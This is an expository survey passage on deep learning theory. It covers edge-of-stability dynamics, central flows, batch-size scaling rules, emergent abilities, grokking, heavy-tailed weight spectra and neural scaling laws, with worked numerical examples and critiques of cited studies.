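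Near any point, a network's loss is approximately a parabola in each of many independent directions. The *sharpness* is the largest of these curvatures, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Textbook analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This guarantees that every step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero.

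Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness and found that this assumption fails. They used *full-batch* gradient descent, which calculates the gradient from all the training examples at each step. The sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η, which they called *progressive sharpening*, and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

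The finding held for eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, for three standard image networks on the full dataset, and for a transformer trained on text. In one run, the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled at 200. The sharpness immediately began to rise again, towards 300, so training was pushing it up to a limit set by the learning rate.

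Engineers could avoid this regime only by using tiny learning rates. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG network grew from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping gradient descent stable throughout would therefore require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps, about a fiftieth as many.

No theory had fully predicted this anomaly. Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured in 2020, based on experiments with random batches, that sharpness rises until it reaches a stability threshold. The parabola correctly predicts the threshold and the first oscillations beyond it. It also predicts that the oscillations will grow without limit, but in real networks they did not.

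### Why the oscillations stop growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the missing mechanism in the next term of the approximation, which describes how the curvature itself changes. For example, in a valley with a level floor, the loss is ½S(z)x², where x is the distance from the floor, z is the position along it, and S(z) is the curvature of the walls. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½S′(z)x², where S′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with z. A step from either wall therefore moves towards the wider, flatter part of the valley, by an amount that grows with the square of the size of the oscillation.

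Let x be the displacement in the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues derived the approximate rules

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2).

Here α is the rate at which following the loss gradient raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The two rules produce a cycle:

1. The sharpness rises past 2/η, because x is small and α is positive.
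2. The oscillations grow.
3. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again.

For example, if α is 2 and β is 100, the sharpness starts to fall when x passes 0.2. After a change of variables, the equations for this cycle match the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which more prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey. Excess sharpness corresponds to the prey and the oscillation to the predators. The Lotka–Volterra model is a template in Humphreys's sense. Damian and colleagues derived the equations from the loss, so using the template here does not depend on any resemblance between networks and animals.

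Over many cycles, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable and that α is positive, so it takes progressive sharpening as given. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

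### Central flows

Following each oscillation becomes very difficult when several directions are unstable, because they affect one another and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, modelled the average path instead. If only one direction is unstable, their *central flow* is

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w is the average position of the weights, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The second term is the push towards flatter regions. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and that value is 2α/β, the square of the threshold in the cycle above. When no direction is unstable, σ² is zero and the central flow is just the gradient flow.

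The theory makes numerical predictions of the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction, and the smoothed training loss. The training loss is higher than the loss on the central flow because the actual weights are up on the valley walls. At a curvature of 2/η, the average extra loss is ½(2/η)σ², or σ²/η. This formula explains how the measured loss can fluctuate while the loss on the central flow steadily falls.

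Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on three image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence models trained to sort, each with a different architecture. The central flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, while the gradient flow drifted away after the sharpness reached 2/η. In one image transformer, the central flow also predicted the average squared oscillation in three unstable directions at once, although the individual oscillations looked erratic. These are strong tests because the theory uses only the loss function, the learning rate and the starting weights, with no constants fitted to the training run.

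The central flow was less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other activation functions with sharp corners. It also tended to be less accurate with *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. Simulating the flow takes far more compute than training the network, so the experiments had to be small. Central flows are therefore an inefficient way to forecast training, though they still help us understand it.

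Central flows have led to a new result about *RMSProp*, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Most researchers thought of such methods as adapting to the curvature they encounter. Cohen and colleagues found that RMSProp also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed the curvature term from RMSProp's central flow, the path entered regions of higher curvature and the loss fell more slowly. The theory did more than redescribe the oscillations, because it suggested this experiment.

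### Extensions in 2026

Cohen and colleagues derived their central flow by an informal averaging argument. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) recovered the flow using the method of multiple scales, an established tool of dynamical systems theory that separates fast changes from slow ones. The paper showed that the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent in a particular regime. The established tool was applied after the prediction had been made, and it helped to explain when the prediction should hold.

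Other models keep some of the detail that the central flow averages away. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so it can reproduce how sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds sharpness at exactly 2/η. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) represents two successive weight positions as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and length.

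In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived both the rod flow and the central flow from a single function of two successive positions. Averaging the rod flow over several cycles gives the central flow. They also extended both to *momentum*, which carries part of each step into the next, and to Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp. Their tests used three networks with about 31,000 to 157,000 weights, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

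| Method | Network | How closely the new flows tracked training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Fully connected, convolutional | Rod flow was 3 to 4 times closer than the next-best flow |
| Gradient descent | Image transformer | All the new flows were within a factor of 2 of one another |
| Adam | Fully connected, transformer | 20 to 30 times closer than the ordinary continuous approximation |
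| Adam | Convolutional | About 6 times closer than the ordinary continuous approximation |

The Adam runs used common practical settings, including a momentum at which an earlier rod flow for Adam had failed. The flows still became less accurate as more directions became unstable. With gradient descent on the fully connected network, the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did. All the experiments used full batches, and Regis and Chewi list extending the flows to small random batches as future work.

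### Batch size and noise

Theorists usually model training on random batches with a *stochastic differential equation*, which is a flow plus continuous random noise. Suppose the gradient from a single example varies around the true gradient with variance v. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to v/B. After T steps with learning rate η, the gradient has moved the weights by an amount proportional to ηT, and the noise has added a variance of η²Tv/B.

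The equation implies a *linear scaling rule*, in which the learning rate increases in proportion to the batch size. For example, with a batch of 256, a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, ηT is 100 and the noise variance is 0.039v. Both values are the same with a batch of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.4 and 250 steps.

Adam needs a different rule, which Malladi and colleagues derived in 2022. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When noise dominates the gradient, this estimate is proportional to 1/√B, so the steps already grow by a factor of √B, and the learning rate has to supply only the other factor of √B. An engineer who quadruples the batch size should therefore double the learning rate. Adam's running averages should also cover the same number of examples as before, so a typical decay setting of 0.999 becomes 0.996.

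These rules can be useful, but the approximation behind them requires small steps. The parabola from earlier shows how it fails. With random noise, x no longer settles at the minimum but keeps varying around it. The stochastic differential equation gives a variance of ηv/(2aB), while exact calculation for the discrete steps gives ηv/(aB(2 − ηa)). For a curvature of 20, the equation underestimates the variance by these factors:

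| Learning rate | True variance ÷ predicted variance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.10 and above | no finite variance |

The approximation is therefore worst near the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues point out that as the batch grows to include the whole training set, the noise disappears and the stochastic differential equation becomes the gradient flow, which is inaccurate once the sharpness reaches 2/η. The scaling rule also treats learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4 as equivalent if the batch size is scaled to match, but their full-batch sharpness limits are 20 and 5. The rule is thus least reliable for large batches, where engineers most want to use one.

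With small batches, the noise is large and the full-batch threshold no longer describes training. In the 2021 edge-of-stability experiments, the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value under stochastic gradient descent. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. Andreyev and Beneventano have since proposed an edge of *stochastic* stability, and a 2026 paper extends their work to momentum. A central flow for random batches may not exist, because noise can send two runs along different paths. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a smooth equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

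There is also evidence for a simpler model. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) reports that Meterez and colleagues used local quadratic approximations to accurately predict training results for a language model with millions of weights. This is surprising because a quadratic model cannot stabilise itself. Batch noise may have kept the language model's sharpness below the stability threshold, where the cubic term matters less. Measuring that sharpness during training would help test this.

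### Are residual networks continuous flows?

Dynamical systems theory can also describe a signal's passage through the layers of a trained network. In a residual network, the signal h changes from one block to the next according to

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ).

A residual layer's update has the same form as a step of Euler's method, which approximates a flow by taking small steps. In 2018, Chen and colleagues introduced *neural ODEs* (ordinary differential equations), which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation and solve it numerically. Neural ODEs are a usable method whether or not ordinary residual networks resemble them. The explanatory claim is that an ordinary residual network is a discrete version of some continuous flow.

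The shared form alone does not establish this, because the steps approximate a flow only if each block changes the signal slightly and neighbouring blocks do nearly the same thing. A block that adds f(h) = −2h to its input h turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. No flow along a line can do that, since the two paths would have to cross, and a flow has only one direction of motion at each point and time. Gradient descent on a parabola does the same thing when ηa = 2, because its steps are also too large to approximate the corresponding flow.

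We can test whether a trained network approximates a flow by replacing each block with two copies that each add half as much to the signal. If it does, its output should barely change. For example, a block that multiplies the signal by 1.1 becomes two blocks that each multiply it by 1.05, for a total of 1.1025. But a block that multiplies the signal by −1 becomes two that each multiply it by 0, which destroys the signal.

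Depth alone does not make a residual network continuous either. Suppose each of 100 blocks would change the signal by about 1, and the designer divides every block's output by 100. The total change is then about 0.1 if the blocks push in unrelated directions, and 1 if they all push in the same direction. If the designer divides by √100 instead, blocks pushing in unrelated directions move the signal in a random walk, with a total change of about 1. In the infinite-depth limits that Simon and colleagues describe, dividing by the depth leads to a smooth path like that of a neural ODE, while dividing by its square root leads to a stochastic differential equation.

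The two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers. Dey and colleagues' results on transferring settings across depth favour designing networks to follow the smooth limit, but Simon and colleagues think it is unclear which limit is more important to study. Many residual networks use neither scaling. The neural ODE picture is therefore accurate for networks that meet its conditions, but not all residual networks do.

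### Why does sharpness rise?

Self-stabilisation explains why sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but neither it nor central flows explain why sharpness rises to that value. Central flows take the rate of sharpening, α, from the network's loss along the trajectory, and would work equally well for any other loss that sharpened in the same way.

The deep linear network partly explains the rise in sharpness. For a single mode with equal weights and the loss ½(s − ab)², the sharpness starts at about s, dips, and then rises to about 2s by the end of training. It ends higher because changing one weight alters the output in proportion to the other weight, and both weights have grown. But this only doubles the sharpness, whereas in the VGG network it rose by a factor of about 350.

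Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It disappears in the kernel limit, where the curvature hardly changes, so it seems connected to rich training. Damian and colleagues cite a proof of sharpening for a two-layer network, and other researchers have found it in simple quadratic models. Nobody has yet used a realistic network's architecture and data to derive how much it will sharpen.

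RMSProp and Adam reach the edge of stability partly for a simpler reason. Their stability depends on the curvature relative to the size of recent gradients. As training succeeds, the gradients shrink and the effective step sizes grow, so these methods can reach the edge of stability even on a parabola, where the curvature is constant.

It is also unclear how sharpness relates to generalisation. Cohen and colleagues explicitly made no claim of a connection in 2021, and their later theory treats the loss as a black box, without reference to layers, features or test data. The theory can predict how a higher learning rate will change the path of the weights, but not whether the final network will be more accurate on new examples.

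## What do emergence, criticality and heavy tails add?

Theories that treat training as a dynamical system follow the weights and largely ignore what the network can do. Complexity science studies how collections of many interacting parts, such as flocks, economies and magnets, behave as a whole, and looks for properties that no single part has. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of water, which is wet although a single molecule is not. Researchers have borrowed three of the field's ideas for neural networks. *Emergence* is the appearance of properties that the individual parts lack. *Criticality* is the behaviour of a system close to a phase transition. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian.

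### Abilities that appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues gave emergence its usual meaning for language models in a 2022 paper. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones (reported in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities.

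A common example of emergence is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss on general text falls smoothly as models grow, so it doesn't predict such a jump. But the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one, and accuracy could have risen gradually between those sizes.

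### Does the scoring create the jump?

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
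|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the middle column, but the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

By the same arithmetic, if the sums in the addition example have four digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. The scores are compatible with gradual improvement, but only measuring accuracy on individual digits could confirm it. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens would need to change to correct each answer, and reported smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks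 by choosing suitable metrics.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit, but its answer is off by 7,000. The jump in fully correct answers matters to anyone who needs correct sums. But if researchers can predict the accuracy per token, they can also predict the jump, so it isn't emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires unpredictability.

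A stronger objection is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues found sharp improvements on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and scored them on the probability they gave to the correct answer. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then rose quickly. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes, so loss predicted these abilities better than size did.

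### One training run or many?

Most scaling curves have one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues (2026, summarised by Berti and colleagues) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs formed two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the networks grew.

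For example, suppose failed training runs score 5%, successful runs score 85%, and the chance of success is 10%, 50% and 90% at three increasing model sizes. The average scores are then 13%, 45% and 77%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size might see 5%, 5% and 85%, and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at the largest size.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained parts of two language models with 80 seeds and found separate groups when they used a continuous loss, so the two groups did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Each run could therefore make a real jump even though the probability of that jump changed gradually.

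Sun and Wang (2025) looked instead at published models, 1,186 on one set of benchmarks and 4,569 on another. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. This is good evidence against a universal threshold, but the models differed in their data and training methods, so jumps at different sizes could have averaged out.

### What complexity science requires

Krakauer and colleagues, who work in complexity science, think this dispute is about the wrong evidence. In their field, a system has emergent properties if a simpler description of it still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses pressure and density to predict how water flows, without tracking molecules. This is a form of coarse-graining, as in renormalization. Emergence need not involve an abrupt change. McKenzie agrees that nobody has shown discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient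 for emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts creates a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly as a control variable changes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
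4. **Novel bases.** The system finds a small set of elements, like an alphabet, from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that come from one task help with different tasks.

The first four concern what happens inside the network, so a curve of test scores cannot establish any of them. A program may fail until a programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression shows it too.

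Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT a more promising case. This transformer was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. If the state of the board were enough to predict the network's outputs, it would be the kind of coarse-grained description they want. A later study argued that the network relied on many separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence that it uses the board representation to be weak.

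Berti and colleagues turn the demand into three questions about an ability: whether a small internal mechanism tracks it, whether changing the mechanism changes the ability, and whether researchers can predict the behaviour from the mechanism alone, without the weights. Researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list in this way.

These questions make the borrowed concept useful because the answers could be no. The five conditions are looser. Linear regression on a few averages of the data also uses a compressed representation, so compression alone does not distinguish emergence from ordinary statistics. The conditions also do not predict which abilities a larger model will gain, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of that.

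### What counts as a phase transition?

Many papers compare sudden abilities to phase transitions. In physics, such a claim needs three things:

- **A control parameter**, such as temperature, which researchers can vary while keeping everything else fixed.
- **An order parameter**, such as magnetisation, whose value distinguishes the phases.
- **Sharpening with size.** In a small system the change is gradual. It gets steeper as the system grows, and is truly abrupt only in the infinite limit.

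In the binary perceptron, the control parameter is the number of examples per weight, and the order parameter is the student's overlap with the teacher. The number of weights also matters. At 1.5 examples per weight, just above the transition, the expected number of students that have an overlap of 0.7 and still fit all the data is about 0.2 with 100 weights and less than one millionth with 1,000. The edge of chaos also meets the standard, with the variance of the starting weights as its control parameter.

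A plot of ability against model size cannot show whether the change sharpens as the system grows, because model size is both the control parameter and the size of the system. Krakauer and colleagues add that "scale" usually combines the number of weights with the amount and content of the data, whereas temperature is a single number.

Gu and colleagues (2025) offer a better candidate. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the facts a language model learned. Below a critical proportion of biographies, the model learned almost none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, so it did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The proportion is a proper control parameter, and the next step would be to test whether the transition sharpens in larger models. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold without borrowing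 from physics. On their account, a model uses its limited capacity where doing so lowers the loss most, so it stores rare facts only once they become common enough in the training data.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early, performs near chance on test data for a long time, and then generalises. The standard examples are small networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face), but Abramov and colleagues (2025) also produced grokking on questions about real-world facts that take several steps to answer.

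In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on part of the MNIST digit set. The network fitted the training data within 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Test accuracy started to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about 1 million. The climb took about nine times as many steps as everything before it, though it looks sudden on the usual logarithmic time axis.

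Test accuracy could serve as an order parameter for grokking. Training time is a poor control parameter because a network in the middle of training is still changing, whereas physicists let a magnet settle at each temperature before measuring it. Dataset size would be a better one. Varma and colleagues (2023) found that further training on a dataset below a critical size can make a network that has grokked lose its ability to generalise. To call this a phase transition, researchers would have to show that the change gets sharper in larger networks.

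Another, simpler explanation is that the network first memorises the examples using large weights, and weight decay then slowly favours a solution with smaller ones. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, weights that receive no other updates take 100,000 steps to shrink to 37% of their size and 460,000 to shrink to 1%. We would therefore expect a long delay, and it should halve if the decay strength doubles. Varma and colleagues give a more detailed version, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. The generalising circuit needs less total weight for the same output, so weight decay eventually favours it.

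Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Prakash and Martin, like an earlier study, saw grokking without weight decay, while the weights were growing. But ordinary gradient descent can also cause delays. A deep linear network stays on a plateau before it learns each pattern, and a formula that involves no phase transition gives the plateau's length.

When Prakash and Martin continued training their digit network without weight decay for 10 million steps, test accuracy fell to about 50% while training accuracy remained perfect. The competing-circuits account does not predict this drop, since it relies on weight decay. Prakash and Martin explain it using the third borrowed idea, heavy tails.

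### Reading quality from the weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of *heavy-tailed self-regularisation* makes the ambitious claim that you can tell how well a network generalises from its weights alone. For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, with N ≥ M, the theory uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the layer stretches signals in different directions.

Random matrix theory supplies the baseline. If the weights are independent with variance 1 and N is four times M, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie between 0.25 and 2.25. Training creates correlations among the weights, which push some eigenvalues far above this range. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, describe the density of these large eigenvalues λ with a power law:

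ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If the tail has 100 eigenvalues, the number that exceed ten times its starting value is about 10 when α is 2, 1 when α is 3, and 0.1 when α is 4. According to the theory, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and about 6, and lower values in this range are better. Values above the range indicate that a layer has learned little, and values below it indicate overfitting.

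A program called WeightWatcher finds the start of the tail and estimates α for each layer. Averaging α over the layers gives a score for the network. Another score, AlphaHat, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue before averaging. In an earlier study of hundreds of published models, AlphaHat predicted trends in accuracy better than measures based only on the size of the weights.

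### The contest and Simpson's paradox

A 2020 contest on predicting generalisation was a harder test because it included poor models as well as good ones. Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 of its image networks and grouped them by depth. Within each group, only training settings such as batch size and weight decay varied.

In every group, a lower α tended to go with higher test accuracy. In the contest's second task, however, the relation reversed in the combined data. A trend that holds within each group but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined is called *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 3.0 and 2.6 and accuracies of 90% and 91%, while two deep ones have α values of 4.0 and 3.6 and accuracies of 94% and 95%. At each depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate, but both deep networks have a higher α and higher accuracy than either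 shallow one.

The table shows the approximate share of pairs that each score orders correctly, averaged over groups and based on Martin and Mahoney's rank correlations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Networks | α | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, object photographs | 71% | 45% |
| Task 2, house numbers | 82% | 77% |

AlphaHat removed the paradox in the second task, which Martin and Mahoney suggest is the likely reason for its earlier success. But it did no better than guessing in the first task, where many of the models were overtrained. Martin and Mahoney introduced the simple average of α after a preliminary look at the contest data, so its success on that data suggests, but does not confirm, that it will work on new models.

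### Independent tests

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, November 2026) tested whether α is connected to performance when researchers intervene on a network. Its 100 networks, trained on handwritten digits, averaged 96.8% accuracy, with a mean α between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, as the theory predicts.

They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. Returning a middle layer to its starting weights usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while giving it fresh random weights lowered it to chance. α was similar after both operations. In larger image and language models, the rank correlation between performance and the α of a randomised layer was between −0.13 and 0.01.

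This experiment does not fully refute the theory, because a layer returned to its starting weights is untrained and a high α describes it correctly. But it does show that one layer's α is a poor guide to whether the network works. A second experiment is stronger evidence against the theory. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept α within one of three ranges throughout training (2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20) and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between them. Even the highest range gave about 90%. A low α is therefore not necessary for this level of performance, although the task was easy and the constraint made all the networks worse than those trained without it.

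AlphaHat can also change when the network's outputs do not. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but if the two layers have α values of 3 and 2, AlphaHat rises by 1. The rescaling does not change α itself. The same kind of rescaling undermined the measurements of information bottleneck theory.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), which replaced the usual normalisation in language models, provides another counterexample. In one comparison, 92.2% of the altered model's layers had an α below 6, against 63.6% for the standard model, but the altered model's validation loss was 27.9% higher. This fits Martin and Mahoney's earlier finding that α can fail when the architecture changes, and it means that α is unreliable for choosing between architectures.

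Engineers nevertheless use α to decide which layers to prune and how fast each layer should learn. These methods may work for other reasons, so their success would not show that α measures generalisation.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many other curves are also nearly straight over a short range. One example is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is Gaussian. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, the distribution's slope on such a plot changes only from −2.0 to −2.3 between 10,000 and 100,000 times the median. With noisy data, few people could distinguish it from a power law over that range.

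Martin and Mahoney warn that a straight line is only a first indication. They quote a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over at least two or three powers of ten on both axes. Most layers are too small for this. If α is 3, the largest of n tail eigenvalues is typically about √n times the value where the tail starts, so covering two powers of ten takes about 10,000 tail eigenvalues. A layer 512 neurons wide has at most 512 eigenvalues, which would cover a factor of about 23 even if all of them were in the tail.

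Statistical tests are a better way to check for a power law than looking at a plot. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) used two tests and concluded that the tail is generally not a power law. It found that most of the spectrum stays random after training and that a few large values contain what the network has learned. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) suggest that another negative result arose because the researchers did not estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together. The criticism is reasonable, but an exponent that depends so much on where the fit begins is a fragile measure of a network's quality.

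### Is the best network at a critical point?

*SETOL* tries to derive α from statistical physics. It treats a trained layer as a student that learns from a teacher, and assumes that what generalises lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. It concludes that an ideal layer has an α of 2, which it describes as a phase boundary between generalisation and overfitting, so it is claiming that networks work best near criticality. The theory also predicts that the eigenvalues in an ideal layer's tail multiply to 1, a condition Martin and Hinrichs compare to a single step of renormalization.

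The derivation is incomplete. One version connects quality with α by assuming that the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/α, an assumption that Martin and Hinrichs say is for illustration. Another version implies that better layers have a higher AlphaHat, whereas earlier work found that better models have a lower one. Martin and Hinrichs attribute the difference to how they normalised the matrices, but they have not rigorously checked this.

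Their main experiment varied the learning rate of a small network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. As the learning rate rose to 16 times its default, α in the larger layer fell towards 2 and the test error fell. At 32 times the default, α dropped below 2 and the error rose sharply. When α was near 2, the tail found by fitting a power law nearly coincided with the tail whose eigenvalues multiply to 1. This agreement is the most specific evidence for the theory, because the two tails are defined differently.

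The learning rate is a proper control parameter, but the experiment used only one network size, so it cannot show whether the change sharpens with size. At the highest learning rate, the *training* error rose along with the test error, which is not what overfitting looks like. A simple alternative explanation is that the steps were too large for the curvature of the loss, which would raise both errors without any critical point.

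Grokking provides a second test of α. In Prakash and Martin's digit network, the average α was 4.0 before the network generalised, 2.9 at its best and 1.1 after the late collapse. The order is right, although 2.9 is some way from 2. In modular addition, α rose above 2 during the collapse, which they interpret as forgetting instead of overfitting. If α can either fall or rise when a network collapses, it is of little use for predicting a collapse.

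For their main signal, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement, and look for eigenvalues that remain far above the random range. SETOL predicts that these "correlation traps" harm generalisation, and many appeared during the collapse in both networks. Weight decay reduced both the traps and the collapse in the digit network. But a few very large weights are enough to create such an eigenvalue, and long training without weight decay could produce such weights. Tracking the largest weights might therefore predict the collapse just as well.

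## How can rival explanations of scaling laws be told apart?

Another power law in deep learning has much better support than the one proposed for weight matrices. The test loss of language models falls predictably as developers increase the number of weights, the training data and the computing power. Researchers found these *neural scaling laws* by measurement, and several groups have since derived them using mathematics from geometry, kernel theory and statistical physics. The derivations give different causes for the same curve, so researchers can't use the curve alone to choose between them.

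### The measured laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the loss of a language model with N weights is proportional to N^(−0.076), over at least five powers of ten. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

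L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the *irreducible loss*, the part that comes from the unpredictability of text and that no model can remove.

The two groups gave developers different advice on how to use a hundredfold increase in computing. Kaplan's exponents imply about 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's imply about 10 times as much of each. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of this difference with two-layer transformers just by changing whether they counted the weights that convert tokens into lists of numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes an earlier study that traced the discrepancy to how each group counted computing operations, warmed up the learning rate and tuned the training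 method.

The irreducible loss also has a large effect on the exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data, they got E = 1.817, A = 478 and α = 0.347. With unlimited data, those values give:

| Weights | Total loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 0.16 |

The reducible part of the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.347 throughout, but fitting a power law to the total loss gives an exponent of about 0.08 from the first two rows and 0.04 from the last two. Kaplan's 0.076 and the Chinchilla value of about 0.35 could therefore describe much the same behaviour. Anyone proposing a theory has to specify which exponent it is meant to explain.

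Developers can use scaling laws without knowing what causes them. For example, OpenAI used models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code.

### Four derivations

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from textbook ideas about regression. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but the photographs that occur in practice vary in far fewer ways. They lie on a *data manifold*, a curved surface whose *intrinsic dimension* d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Suppose a network with N weights divides this surface into N cells with sides of length s. Filling d dimensions takes N = s^(−d) cells, so s = N^(−1/d). A ReLU network is linear within each cell, and a linear approximation to a smooth function has an error proportional to s².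 The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d).

Using 16 times as many weights reduces the loss by a factor of 256 when the data manifold has two dimensions, but by only 19% when it has 53. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues also connected scaling exponents to the manifold's dimension.

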